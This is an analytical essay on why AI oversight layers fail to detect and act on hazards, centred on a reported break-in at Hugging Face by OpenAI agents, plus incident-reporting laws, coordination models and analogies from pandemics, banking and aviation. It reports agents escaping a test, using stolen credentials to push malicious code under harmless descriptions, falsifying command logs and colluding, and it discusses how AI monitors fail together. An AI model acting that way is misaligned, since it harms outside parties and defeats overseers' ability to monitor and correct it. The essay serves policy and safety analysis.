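Greenblatt reports that the analysis agents made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time. One agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two datasets. A sweep for falsified commands found 96 transcripts but missed several, including that of the agent that had started the main message board. The investigators suspect that such falsification was often too complicated for the model to follow.

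The model also tended to side with the agents it was reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to propose malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first analysis might have exaggerated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the code.

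The investigators also could not rule out that the model had lied to them. They saw no specific case, but they were "not confident we would have detected it if it occurred". They thought reading the transcripts might have made the model more inclined to collude. Better prompts reduced some of the errors. A person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of them, but people could not have done the work in the time available.

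Layers of oversight can fail together when the developer and outside groups both use AI models to monitor for hazards. OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents is an AI model. If an outside group relies on a model from the same company, both OpenAI and the group may miss behaviour that the model wrongly accepts or cannot follow. Using another company's model would probably help only partly. Hossain and colleagues studied panels of AI judges and found that leading models from three companies tended to make the same errors.

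The overseers also read the same kind of evidence. Many models write out their reasoning as they work, called a *chain of thought*. OpenAI's monitor and the Hugging Face investigators read it, and Transluce negotiated access to it. One of Apollo's four questions is whether reasoning about subverting human control would be detectable. If models' written reasoning became less informative, all these overseers would lose their clearest signal at about the same time.

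That may already be happening. Korbak and colleagues write that the monitorability of the most advanced models is getting worse, and quote OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, calling it "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction". Korbak had worked on the cause of a drop in the monitorability of OpenAI's Astra models. The dismissed researchers are in dispute with the company, but they and its chief scientist agree on this point.

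### Reasons not to look

Overseers may also miss a hazard because they are not trying to see it. Sociologists have argued that organisations sometimes avoid inconvenient knowledge.

Linsey McGoey argues in *The Logic of Strategic Ignorance* (2012) that ignorance can be an asset, because an institution that did not know about a danger can later deny responsibility for it instead of having to explain what it did. Experiments on individuals support the basic idea. *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) pooled studies in which people could easily find out how their choice would affect somebody else. About 40% avoided finding out, and generous choices were roughly 16 percentage points less common than when people received the information automatically. Most of these choices had small stakes, so they are only a rough guide to how a ministry or company behaves.

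Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) describes a less calculating process, the *normalisation of deviance*. People see a warning sign, nothing terrible follows, and they gradually come to treat the sign as normal rather than as evidence of danger.

If McGoey is right, a weak ability to respond to hazards can weaken detection. Suppose an overseer with the power to act examines every case and misses 30% of the hazards. A similar overseer without that power examines only half the cases, because it would be blamed for findings it could not act on. It misses 65% of the hazards. Giving it the power to act would cut its misses to 30% even with the same tests, though anyone counting its misses would recommend better tests.

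AI oversight shows signs of both processes, though none is conclusive. Several OpenAI researchers told the Hugging Face investigators that the models involved had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. If staff had already come to expect the boards from these models, that would help explain why the on-call staff saw no need to stop the run on 27 June. But the researchers were speaking weeks after the attack, and may have recognised the pattern only in hindsight.

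Another sign comes from METR, which has no right to enter any company. Greenblatt and the METR investigators stand by their conclusions, but they acknowledge that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. Other groups that depend on invitations are under the same pressure, which pushes them all in the same direction.

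Governments may show a version of this. The World Internet Conference found that most of the 24 countries it assessed were relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation but weaker in technical evaluation, verification and accountability. An office that cannot test a model will seldom find a hazard that it has to respond to. But these results fit equally well with a more mundane explanation, that governments find it easier to open an office than to hire people who can test an AI system.

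Strategic ignorance is more plausible for regulators and for managers with deadlines than for evaluators, so it probably doesn't explain why every layer misses a hazard. The main evidence against it is that METR, Redwood Research, Apollo and Transluce look harder than nearly anybody despite having almost no power to act. Research groups earn their reputation from findings, so knowledge they cannot act on is still useful to them. OpenAI and Anthropic also found embarrassing incidents by searching their own old records.

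### What outsiders found for themselves

Some overseers do notice hazards without the developer's help. Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder. Fischer and Presta (2026) describe in *AI Goes Off Script* how Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test. Google told the public nearly two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment, so the newspaper evidently had another source. Fischer and Presta also report that the EU's AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure about the Hugging Face attack insufficient and opened an investigation, which suggests that an overseer can notice when a developer has told it too little.

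Researchers can study public products without anyone's permission. Platformer describes a study in which Transluce tested chatbots in conversations with 690,853 simulated users in distress. GPT-4o encouraged delusions in 82% of chats, compared with about 6% for the newer GPT-5.6 Sol and 36% for Grok 4.5, the worst of the current models. The simulated users were language models, so the study has some of the problem of AI checking AI. However, people rated how realistic the simulated users were, and Transluce published the transcripts.

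These examples show that the coupling is far from total. In each one, though, the hazard had reached somebody outside the developer or was in a product that anyone could use. If a developer misses 30% of hazards and outsiders would notice half of those on their own, joint misses fall to 15%. But if only a third of the missed hazards ever leave the company, outsiders can notice only half of that third, and joint misses fall only to 25%. An agent that takes over a research cluster and touches nothing beyond it is an example of a hazard that never leaves.

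## Why would overseers who know of a hazard all fail to act?

The most obvious reason why overseers who know of a hazard might all fail to act is a lack of authority. If every overseer learned tomorrow that agents had taken over a research cluster inside an AI company, the company could start shutting the agents down within the hour. The European Commission could ask the company questions, and most of the others could publish a warning or call someone. Overseers may also run out of time, and those with power share several reasons not to use it.

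### What each overseer can order today

A developer can stop a training run, withdraw a model or delay a release without asking anyone. Every other layer of oversight has to persuade the developer, compel it, or block its product within a country, as Indonesia and Malaysia did with Grok.

The EU's AI Office comes closest to being able to compel companies to act. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes powers that are used in stages. The Office starts by demanding documents. If those don't settle the matter, it can evaluate the model itself, with access to the source code. Only then does the Commission ask the company to change, restrict or withdraw the model. The maximum fine for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would be more than €9 billion.

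These powers suit a negotiation better than an emergency. Before the Commission asks for a measure, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the company. Under Article 93, as the European Commission publishes it, the Commission can make the company's commitments binding and declare the case closed. The article contains no procedure for an urgent order. Withdrawal and recall are also meant for models on the market, but the main model in the Hugging Face attack was a prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. The Office is small, too. Its evaluation unit had 36 people a few days before the powers began, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Christoph cites a recommendation that the EU should have at least 160 people supervising these models by 2030.

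American states have less power to act on a hazard. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. The act, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The office reviews these reports and may pass them on, but it cannot order a company to act on them. Only the Attorney General can sue over a breach, for a penalty of at most $1 million per violation. The only injunctions the act itself provides for protect employees from retaliation, so a judge could use SB 53 to protect an engineer who warned about a model but could not use it to stop the model.

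A stronger 2024 California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to maintain a kill switch and submit to annual outside audits, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Under one provision of the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. This resembles a licence, but the statement mainly identifies the company, its addresses and its owners. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wiley, puts the fine for not filing one at $1,000 a day. The new state office that will receive these statements can also write rules, so its powers to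 demand information may grow.

The federal government has made demands without much law behind them. The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, called for immediate incident reports in October, and Hoefer reports that it put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing the process. But Fischer and Presta, writing on 30 November, found no federal law that clearly requires companies to report when their agents break out. The demand therefore seems to rest on political pressure, which may work while the companies want the government's goodwill. Six of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord in late September that commits them to controls and audits.

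The UK's AI Security Institute, its American counterpart (the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) and private evaluators can order nothing.

| Layer | What it can demand | Can it order a developer to change or stop? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Anything from its own staff | Yes, for its own models | None |
| EU AI Office and Commission | Documents, information, access to models | They can request measures, up to withdrawal from the market | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
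| California | Incident reports, summaries of internal risk assessments | No | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, from January 2027 | The same, plus a disclosure statement | Not on safety grounds | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| US federal bodies | Nothing under any clear reporting law | No power specific to AI models | None specific to AI models |
| Government AI institutes | What developers agree to | No | None |
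| Outside evaluators | What developers agree to | No | None |

In the four-overseer example, joint failures rose from 25.7% to 47.5% when only one of the four could act. The table looks more like that case than the original, at least for a hazard moving quickly inside a company.

### Why California's threshold left out the Hugging Face break-in

On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the OpenAI hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. That is a defensible reading of the act, though it sounds absurd.

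SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) or loss of control over a model counts if it results in death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts if the risk has materialised, and the act defines such a risk as one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than a billion dollars in damage. Nobody died or was hurt at Hugging Face, and the damage was far less than a billion dollars.

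The remaining kind of incident is deception, in which a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) thought that the agents might have used deception, although in July nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. They thought it arguable that the evaluation was not designed to elicit the behaviour, since it was meant to measure hacking skill inside a closed environment. They found the increase in catastrophic risk hardest to show, because the harm was small and far from mass death.

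The case for reporting is stronger now than it was in July, at least on deception, because Greenblatt and the METR investigators found that some of the agents had falsified records of the commands they ran. The break-in also matches two of the kinds of conduct the act associates with catastrophe, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control. But it fell short on scale, so a company that wanted to avoid reporting could still honestly say that a small break-in didn't demonstrate a risk of a billion-dollar one.

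Arnold and Llerena object that this gets the order wrong, because officials would often need a report to find out whether an incident indicates a greater risk. They would extend the duty to surprising events that reveal dangerous abilities or failed safeguards, even if nobody was harmed. The state's view also has some merit. Its spokesperson told Mission Local that the act was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable, and an office that receives hundreds of minor reports may miss a serious one.

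New York and Illinois copied California's definition almost word for word. When their laws take effect in January, three state offices will have the same gap in their reporting duties, so all three will miss any incident that falls into it. The identical driver cards in the Westinghouse reactors shared a weakness in the same way.

California still has other options. Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the hack, and companies can also break SB 53 by ignoring their own published frameworks. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports such an allegation from the Midas Project, a watchdog group. OpenAI's May 2026 framework promised to assign each new model a risk tier for each of four dangers, including loss of control. According to the Midas Project, OpenAI has since released several models without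 assigning any tiers. OpenAI says it is confident that it complies. Even if the allegation of at least three violations held up, the maximum penalty for three would be $3 million.

### What the European duty may miss

The EU AI Act requires the developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). According to DLA Piper (2025), an incident is serious if it involves death or serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

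OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office, though the blog post came first if Benifei's complaint is right. Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report it. Fischer and Presta think the definition of a serious incident arguably doesn't cover the attack, since it caused none of the listed harms. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the attack was reportable but that future ones may not be. The Commission's guidelines list cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, but they aren't binding.

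The disagreement matters because, if the threshold is unclear, a company's lawyers decide whether a regulator gets a formal report, and the regulator has to learn of unreported cases some other way. In Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no official report on a separate security incident known as RubyGems. The AI Office knew about it anyway and was in contact with the company.

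It is also uncertain whether the AI Act covers models in testing, because it excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the Commission's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic as raising the question of whether the act covers models that escape a test. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports lawyers' view that the exclusion puts testing outside the act, while Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the act may apply to a model even if the company never releases it. The exclusion does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, which gives the Commission a possible basis for applying the act, but that phrase describes a planned trial outside the laboratory and fits an accidental escape badly.

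In the opening example, agents take over a company's research cluster and touch nothing beyond it. Nobody is hurt, so the three state laws probably don't require a report. None of the EU's listed harms has happened, and the model may be one that the act excludes. The American agencies' guidance does cover the case. Hoefer explains that it defines a "super intelligence control incident" as one where an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, whether or not anyone outside the developer is affected. It also defines near misses. But the guidance is voluntary, so no one is required to apply the definition that would catch the most dangerous cases.

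### Reporting deadlines and the speed of agents

The agents took control of several of Hugging Face's clusters in under 13 hours, which is shorter than any of the legal deadlines. The shortest deadline is 24 hours, and it applies in California and New York only when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Otherwise, the deadline is 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California.

Each deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident or has good reason to believe it happened. The table counts the deadlines from 27 June, when OpenAI's on-call staff traced the agents' message board, and from 20 July, when the company connected its agents to Hugging Face, regardless of whether the incident met any legal threshold. The EU row uses the five-day limit that the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) sets for a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have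 signed this voluntary code.

| Rule | Deadline | If the clock started on 27 June | If the clock started on 20 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York, imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 28 June | 21 July |
| New York and Illinois, from January 2027 | 72 hours | 30 June | 23 July |
| EU Code of Practice, cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 2 July | 25 July |
| California | 15 days | 12 July | 4 August |

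Every deadline in the last column falls at least eight days after Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July, so a report would have helped the authorities learn about the attack but not stop it. If the clock had started on 27 June, a 72-hour rule would have given New York a report 11 days before the break-in on 11 July. Under California's rule, the report would have come the day after the break-in.

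The event that triggers a reporting deadline matters more than the deadline's length. A law that covered near misses could have triggered the deadline in June, if the on-call staff had recognised the message board as a near miss. Shortening California's deadline from 15 days to 72 hours would have made no difference without a change to the definition of a reportable incident.

None of these rules sets a deadline for the office that receives the report, though California's and New York's offices must review reports. Reports are exempt from public records laws, and both states will publish only anonymised summaries once a year. Arnold and Llerena worry that the information will sit in an agency with little authority. A state office could then know about a hazard for months while the bodies able to act on it remained unaware.

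The EU took a while to act even with its new powers. Constantin reports that on 9 October Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, announced that the AI Office had sent its first formal requests for information to providers of the most advanced models. The requests covered security (including whether models run in environments they can't break out of), outside evaluation, and monitoring of how people use the models. That was ten weeks after the powers began and about three months after the break-in. Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients and that both had already handed over documents the Office judged insufficient.

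Arnold and Llerena argue that many incident reports can wait, because the engineers who write them are often also containing the damage. They suggest sending a brief notice immediately and a full account later. OpenAI came to a similar view after the Medicare breach. According to Fischer and Presta, it apologised for waiting to finish its internal investigation when it could have shared preliminary findings.

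### Pressures that weigh on everyone

A developer has the authority to act and is often the first to know of a hazard, so a lack of authority or time can't explain why it would fail to act. The OpenAI executives who reportedly took no action on a warning about monitoring in the spring were trying to keep to a release date.

Competition puts the same pressure on every developer. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause if its models' abilities outran its safeguards. In February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contained that promise, and dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. It argued that if one developer stopped while others carried on without strong safeguards, the world could end up less safe. Critics called this a broken promise. The argument is reasonable as far as it goes, but any of Anthropic's rivals could also use it, so it is a shared cause of inaction. If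 each company refuses to stop because the others won't, they will all carry on even if they all see the danger.

Some people at these companies seem to want AI development to slow down. Nolan and Forlini report that on 14 September Sam Altman called for federal regulation and for government help in negotiating a treaty with China to slow AI development. Mission Local reports that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies have signed a letter calling for a slowdown. Calling for a slowdown is much easier than pausing, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that same month, after rating its hacking ability "critical", the highest level in the company's safety framework. Yet an executive can consistently want everyone to slow down and refuse to slow down alone, for reasons explained in the next example.

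Governments face a similar problem with one another. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both California bills, joined other lawmakers on 3 September in asking developers to slow down, but did not ask for a full pause. Wiener told Mission Local that anyone can already download many AI models and that developers overseas built many of them.

President Trump told foreign leaders on 19 November that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. His administration has also wanted a single federal law to replace state laws, according to a Wiley briefing. Washington did act in October, with the Super Intelligence Force and its reporting demand, but neither gives any body the power to stop a model.

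The EU has also softened its law, through an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus that postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028. The amendment did not change the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, which began on schedule, so the delay is weaker evidence that the EU has lost the will to act than it looks.

Elections slow all the overseers down at about the same time. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported on 24 November that Brussels was looking to a global AI agreement after the American midterms. Wiener was running for Congress while calling for a slowdown, and had received hundreds of thousands of dollars in support from employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. The money came from staff rather than the companies, and these facts don't show that it changed Wiener's position. They do show that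 the same few firms can matter to several layers of oversight at once, as the source of the hazard, of the information about it and, through their staff, of campaign support.

### Three developers and a pause

A small example shows why knowing about a danger may not be enough. Three developers all know that their next models are dangerous. A developer that pauses loses 4 in sales and market position. If all three pause, the danger passes and each gains 6, for a net gain of 2. If even one carries on, the danger remains, and any developer that paused loses 4 and gains nothing. A developer that carries on neither gains nor loses anything.

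Suppose each developer thinks that each of the others will pause with probability *p*, independently. Both will then pause with probability *p*², and pausing is worth

6*p*² − 4

The expected payoff from pausing is positive only if *p*² is more than two thirds, so *p* must be above about 0.82. A developer that is 80% sure that each rival will pause expects both to pause 64% of the time, so pausing is worth 3.84 − 4, a small loss. All three developers reason this way and carry on, though each knows of the danger and would be better off if they all stopped.

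Better evidence of the danger would not help them, because the example already assumes they are certain of it. They lack confidence in each other, and this problem gets worse with more developers. Six developers with the same costs and gains would each need to be 92% sure of every one of the other five.

The example makes pausing easier than it might be, because it gives no reward for carrying on while the others stop. Suppose a developer that carried on gained 1 by taking its rivals' customers. Each would then have to be 89% sure of the others. If the reward were more than 2, no amount of trust would be enough, because each developer would do better by carrying on even if the other two were certain to pause. Promises would then fail, and only a penalty could keep all three paused. Nobody knows how large the reward is, but the companies' hurry suggests that they don't think it is small.

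The example is also too pessimistic because a pause by one company often does some good by itself. If pausing alone brought a benefit of 1, for instance by preventing an accident on the company's own premises, the threshold would drop to 0.71. When the whole hazard lies in one company's model, that company can act without waiting for others. OpenAI could withdraw a misbehaving prototype in July without asking whether Google would do the same. The waiting problem applies to dangers that any of several developers could cause, such as a general ability to build weapons or to escape human control. These are also the dangers that would most need a joint response.

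### Relying on the next guard

The three developers wait for fear of acting alone, but overseers can also fail to act because they assume that someone else will. Scott Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, argued that adding guards to a nuclear site can make it less secure. Besides the risk of common failures, he described shirking, where each guard relaxes because the others are there to do the work.

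The effect has to be large to cancel the benefit of an extra guard. If one guard ignores a tenth of all alarms, two guards are no better than one only if each ignores nearly a third. With four guards, each would have to ignore 56%. This assumes the guards fail independently. If a shared cause can also stop all the guards together, much less shirking is enough to cancel the benefit, as with the fifth overseer in the earlier example.

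American AI policy offers several opportunities for this kind of reliance. In 2024, Congressman Ro Khanna and seven other Californian members of Congress asked Newsom to reject SB 1047. Khanna told Mission Local this year that the federal level is the better place to regulate, and he wants a federal AI safety institute that would regulate reinforcement learning, but the federal government has no comprehensive AI law. When asked about the veto, Newsom's office pointed to SB 53, but the officials who administer SB 53 say it doesn't cover the hack.

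Each of these positions is reasonable on its own, and the federal government may well be the right body to act. Arnold and Llerena also expect it to lead on national security, where states lack expertise and standing. But the argument that another body is better placed to act makes sense only if that body can and will act. An overseer that defers to another should be able to name the power the other would use.

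### What a fire alarm does

*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) draws on a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley asked people to fill in a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Of the people who were alone, 75% left to report the smoke. When three people sat together, somebody reported it in only three of eight groups. If people in groups had acted as they did alone, somebody would have reported it in about 98% of groups.

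Eight groups are very few, but the gap is very large, and adding people made it less likely that anyone would report. Most of the people who stayed in the room said afterwards that they had decided it wasn't a fire. They had looked at their companions, who were also trying to appear calm. By the definitions used here, this was a detection failure at the interpreting step, caused by other people's failure to react. Overseers in one layer may likewise conclude that a warning was wrong if they see no one else respond to it.

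Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm does more than report a fire, since smoke is better evidence of one. The alarm also creates *common knowledge*: everyone knows there may be a fire, everyone knows that the others know, and so on. People can then leave without looking foolish. Yudkowsky predicted that nothing would play this role for advanced AI, and that shortly before it was too late, people would still disagree about whether it was time to worry.

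In the example of the three developers, an alarm can lead them to pause even though each already knows privately of the danger. Suppose each thinks it 90% likely that a given rival also knows, and 90% likely that a rival who knows will pause. The probability that this rival pauses is then 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, just below the threshold, so nobody pauses. If all three hear an alarm together, they no longer doubt that the others know. The probability rises to 0.9, both rivals pause 81% of the time, and pausing is now worth 0.86.

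The Hugging Face attack was highly public, yet the leading developers did not pause. Either the incident was not alarming enough to convince them, or they had common knowledge of the danger and still did not trust each other to stop. A public warning can only prompt a group to act if it was already close to acting. It can even discourage action, because everyone who has heard the warning can also see that nobody else is acting.

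### Honest doubt

Many overseers hold back because they doubt that the danger is as great as others believe, or that the proposed remedy would help, rather than because they lack will. In their letter to Newsom, the members of Congress called the concerns behind SB 1047 "hypothetical", and in 2024 they largely were. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that drastic measures against speculative dangers can cause harm themselves, for example by concentrating AI in a few hands, and that governments should prefer to reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient.

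The evidence from 2026 can support either side. Agents broke out and attacked outsiders, which critics had once dismissed as science fiction. But most of the attacks exposed no personal data, nobody died, and engineers contained the agents once they noticed them. Someone who thought catastrophe very unlikely in 2024 could reasonably have become more worried since then, but not enough to shut down a laboratory.

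Small differences in judgement can lead overseers to opposite decisions. Suppose a pause does 4 units of harm and would prevent 100 if the danger is real. Pausing is then worthwhile to anyone who thinks the danger is more than 4% likely. An overseer who puts the probability at 10% will pause and one who puts it at 2% will not, and the evidence may be too weak to show which of them is wrong.

Disbelieving a warning counts as a detection failure, so many apparent response failures may be failures of interpretation that better evidence would fix. One way to tell honest doubt from an excuse is to see whether the doubter tries to find out. The AI Office found OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents insufficient and demanded more. Members of Congress have asked OpenAI for its records, with little success. Someone who calls a danger unproven but opposes the tests, audits or reports that would settle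 the matter probably has another reason for not acting.

Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, warn that demanding strong evidence before regulating can keep governments from ever getting it, because companies hold much of it. California's reporting threshold has this defect. The state receives a report only after serious harm or a demonstrated increase in catastrophic risk, so an official who doubts the danger will receive very little that could change their mind. The threshold also keeps sceptics from getting the best evidence that they are right, which would be a run of harmless near misses.

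### When it helps to act together

Correlated failures were harmful in the four-overseer example because any one overseer could stop the hazard. The three developers are in the opposite position, since the hazard gets through if any one of them carries on.

Suppose each of three bodies acts on a known hazard 70% of the time. If only one needs to act, at least one does so 97.3% of the time when they decide independently, but only 70% of the time when their decisions are perfectly correlated. If a pause requires all three to act, it succeeds 34.3% of the time when they decide independently, and perfect correlation roughly doubles that to 70%.

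When a single body can stop a hazard, such as an escaped agent attacking one company, it is best if overseers have different information, different bosses and different reasons to hesitate. Nobody can end a race between developers alone, so it helps to have a shared trigger, such as a treaty, a common rule or a government order. With a shared trigger, each developer also needs less confidence that its rivals will pause. If a developer's two rivals are certain to act alike, it needs to be only 67% sure that they will pause, compared with 82% sure of each if they decide separately.

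With a shared trigger, a single error could affect every developer, either by stopping them all unnecessarily or by failing to stop any of them. A false alarm would also cost all of them money, and after one or two they would be slower to trust the next alarm. A body that controlled the trigger would need to be right more often than any single developer does now, but the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when its powers began.

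## In other fields, were warnings missed or left unheeded?

The director-general of the World Health Organization (WHO) can alert every country to an epidemic at once by declaring a "public health emergency of international concern". WHO declared one for COVID-19 on 30 January 2020, and most governments then did little for a month. Investigations of bank failures, air crashes, storms and surprise attacks have often found much the same thing: somebody gave a warning in time, and those who could have acted on it did not. This record suggests that response is generally weaker than detection, but investigators know how events turned out, which makes old warnings look clearer than they did at the time.

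### The lost month

WHO learned of a cluster of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan, China, on 31 December 2019 by three routes. Health officials in Taiwan emailed, a system that scans public sources picked up a news report, and WHO's China office saw an official bulletin. This chronology comes from the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *COVID-19* (2021), the main international inquiry. All three routes led back to notices that Wuhan's health commission had issued within about a day, so if the commission had kept quiet, all three might have failed together.

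WHO alerted every government to the outbreak on 5 January. Its emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January and could not agree whether to recommend declaring an emergency. A week later it recommended declaring one, by which time there were 98 cases in 18 countries outside China. The Independent Panel thought the outbreak had probably met the criteria by 22 January, so indecision delayed the declaration by about eight days.

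Governments then lost more time than WHO had. By 4 February there were 176 cases outside China, and the count was doubling about every six days. At that pace, a government that waited a month would face roughly thirty times as many cases, although early counts also depend on how hard people look for cases. Health Policy Watch's *Sweeping Report on COVID Pandemic* quotes the panel calling February 2020 "a lost month".

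This looks like a response failure, since everyone had heard the alarm, but many governments had detection failures too. According to the development magazine D+C, the panel also concluded that most governments neither understood the threat well enough nor knew what to do about it. Many also seem not to have realised that this alarm was the highest WHO could raise. They pressed WHO to call the outbreak a pandemic, a word that the international health regulations do not use, and it did so on 11 March.

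There is a record of what President Trump understood about the coronavirus and when. Dahl (2020), in *Warnings Unheeded, Again*, recounts that an intelligence briefer told Trump on 23 January that the virus did not appear very deadly. On 7 February Trump told the journalist Bob Woodward that it spread through the air and was deadlier than even a severe flu, but he took no decisive action. In Trump's case, then, the failure was one of detection in January and one of response from early February at the latest. Dahl adds that Trump's failures cannot explain why so many other countries, and many American states, were just as slow.

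Some governments did act, which is the best evidence that others could have. Harvard Gazette's *Experts urge global reform before deadlier pandemic emerges* (2021) reports the panel's argument that the pandemic was preventable, because several countries that acted straight after the declaration had low death tolls. WHO had told these countries no more than it told the rest. Some had other advantages, such as recent experience of SARS, a related disease, so the comparison doesn't prove that every government could have done as well.

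Earlier outbreaks had shown the same delay between noticing and acting. In the 2003 SARS outbreak, Chinese experts sent a report marked "top secret" to the provincial health bureau, where no official authorized to open it was available for three days. Fernandez de Cordoba Farini, in *Preparedness efforts for health threats*, also cites a 2015 survey of the national offices that report outbreaks to WHO. Among respondents, 40% worried that reporting a possible emergency would damage their country's image, and 33% worried about tourism or trade. AI companies have similar reasons to keep quiet about incidents.

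### Thirty-one open findings

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, a day after customers withdrew more than $40 billion. Seven weeks later, the Federal Reserve published a review of its own conduct, led by Michael Barr, then its vice chair for supervision. When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, meaning faults that examiners had told it to fix and had not yet confirmed were fixed. That was about three times as many as similar banks had.

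In 2020, 2021 and 2022, examiners noted weaknesses in how the bank managed the risk from rising interest rates, but they issued no formal finding about them until November 2022. They had also begun to prepare an enforcement agreement, but the bank failed before they delivered it. Barr's team concluded that supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was, and had not made it fix the problems they did find quickly enough. Supervisors therefore missed some of the bank's problems, but they had recorded 31 faults and so knew about others. Staff told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to lighten the burden on banks and to collect more evidence before acting.

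California's banking regulator supervised the bank alongside the Federal Reserve, and its review similarly found slow follow-up. The two supervisors worked closely together, so they were not really independent checks.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) had described this weakness after the 2008 financial crisis. Its staff paper *The Making of Good Supervision* (2010) separated a supervisor's *ability to act* from its *will to act*. Ability covers legal authority, resources, a clear strategy, sound internal organisation and working relations with other agencies. Will depends on a clear mandate, independence, accountability, skilled staff and a healthy distance from the industry. This split resembles the one between authority and will used here, but it has no separate category for time and counts staffing and organisation as part of ability.

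The Federal Reserve had the legal authority to force changes at Silicon Valley Bank, so it mainly lacked the will to act. Congress and the Federal Reserve had loosened the requirements for banks of that size in 2018 and 2019, and Barr thought the change had also made supervisors less assertive.

### Two crashes and three days

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. Software known as MCAS had repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. On 7 November the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for handling the fault, and Boeing began work on a software fix. In December, FAA staff estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. A committee of the US House of Representatives made the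 estimate public a year later.

The estimate covered several decades and a fleet many times larger than the few hundred aircraft then flying, so the risk over the months needed for the fix must have looked small. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after the same software failure, killing 157 people.

Regulators everywhere could read the FAA's order for more than four months, and none of them grounded the aircraft. Then nearly all of them did within three days: China on 11 March, the European Union on 12 March and the United States on 13 March. The FAA said on 12 March that it saw no basis for a grounding, then ordered one the next day, citing new evidence from the crash site and satellite data.

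The regulators influenced one another's decisions. Most relied on the FAA, which had certified the aircraft, so the others adopted its judgement that new instructions were enough and did not ground the aircraft. After the second crash, each country that grounded it made it harder for the others to keep flying it, and the grounding spread around the world. The FAA's earlier conduct counts as a response failure, since it knew of the fault, had quantified it and took a measure that proved inadequate.

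### Storms that forecasters saw coming

Weather forecasters detect threats better than almost any other kind of overseer, so their field shows what goes wrong when detection mostly works. *Learning from the past in moving to the future* (Coughlan de Perez, Berse and colleagues, 2022) reviewed twelve weather disasters from 2000 to 2022: the six deadliest, the three costliest (all storms in the United States and Puerto Rico), and the three costliest elsewhere. It found that forecasts existed before all twelve, and that the largest gaps were in communicating warnings and in being able to respond.

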